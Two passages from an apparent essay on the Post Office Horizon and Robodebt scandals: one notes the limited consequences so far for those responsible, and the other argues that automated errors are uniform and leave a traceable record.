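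The people behind Horizon have faced few consequences so far. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer from 2015 to 2019, has a disciplinary case to answer, but she is accused of not cooperating fully with the public inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. A police investigation is continuing. In October 2026 the government's compensation advisory board was still worried that legal regulators lack the powers to investigate those involved, Rose (2026) reports in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*.

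Automation can make mistakes easier to correct and trace. When a single formula produces hundreds of thousands of false debts, they all contain the same mistake, so one ruling could in principle correct them all. If a thousand careless officials had made the errors, somebody would have to find them one at a time. The formula also leaves a record. An investigator can rerun Robodebt's calculation on any recipient's file and see exactly where the $5,200 came from, which isn't possible with an official's impression that somebody was lying. In both scandals the organisation had such a record for years, but it made no difference until the people it accused went to court.
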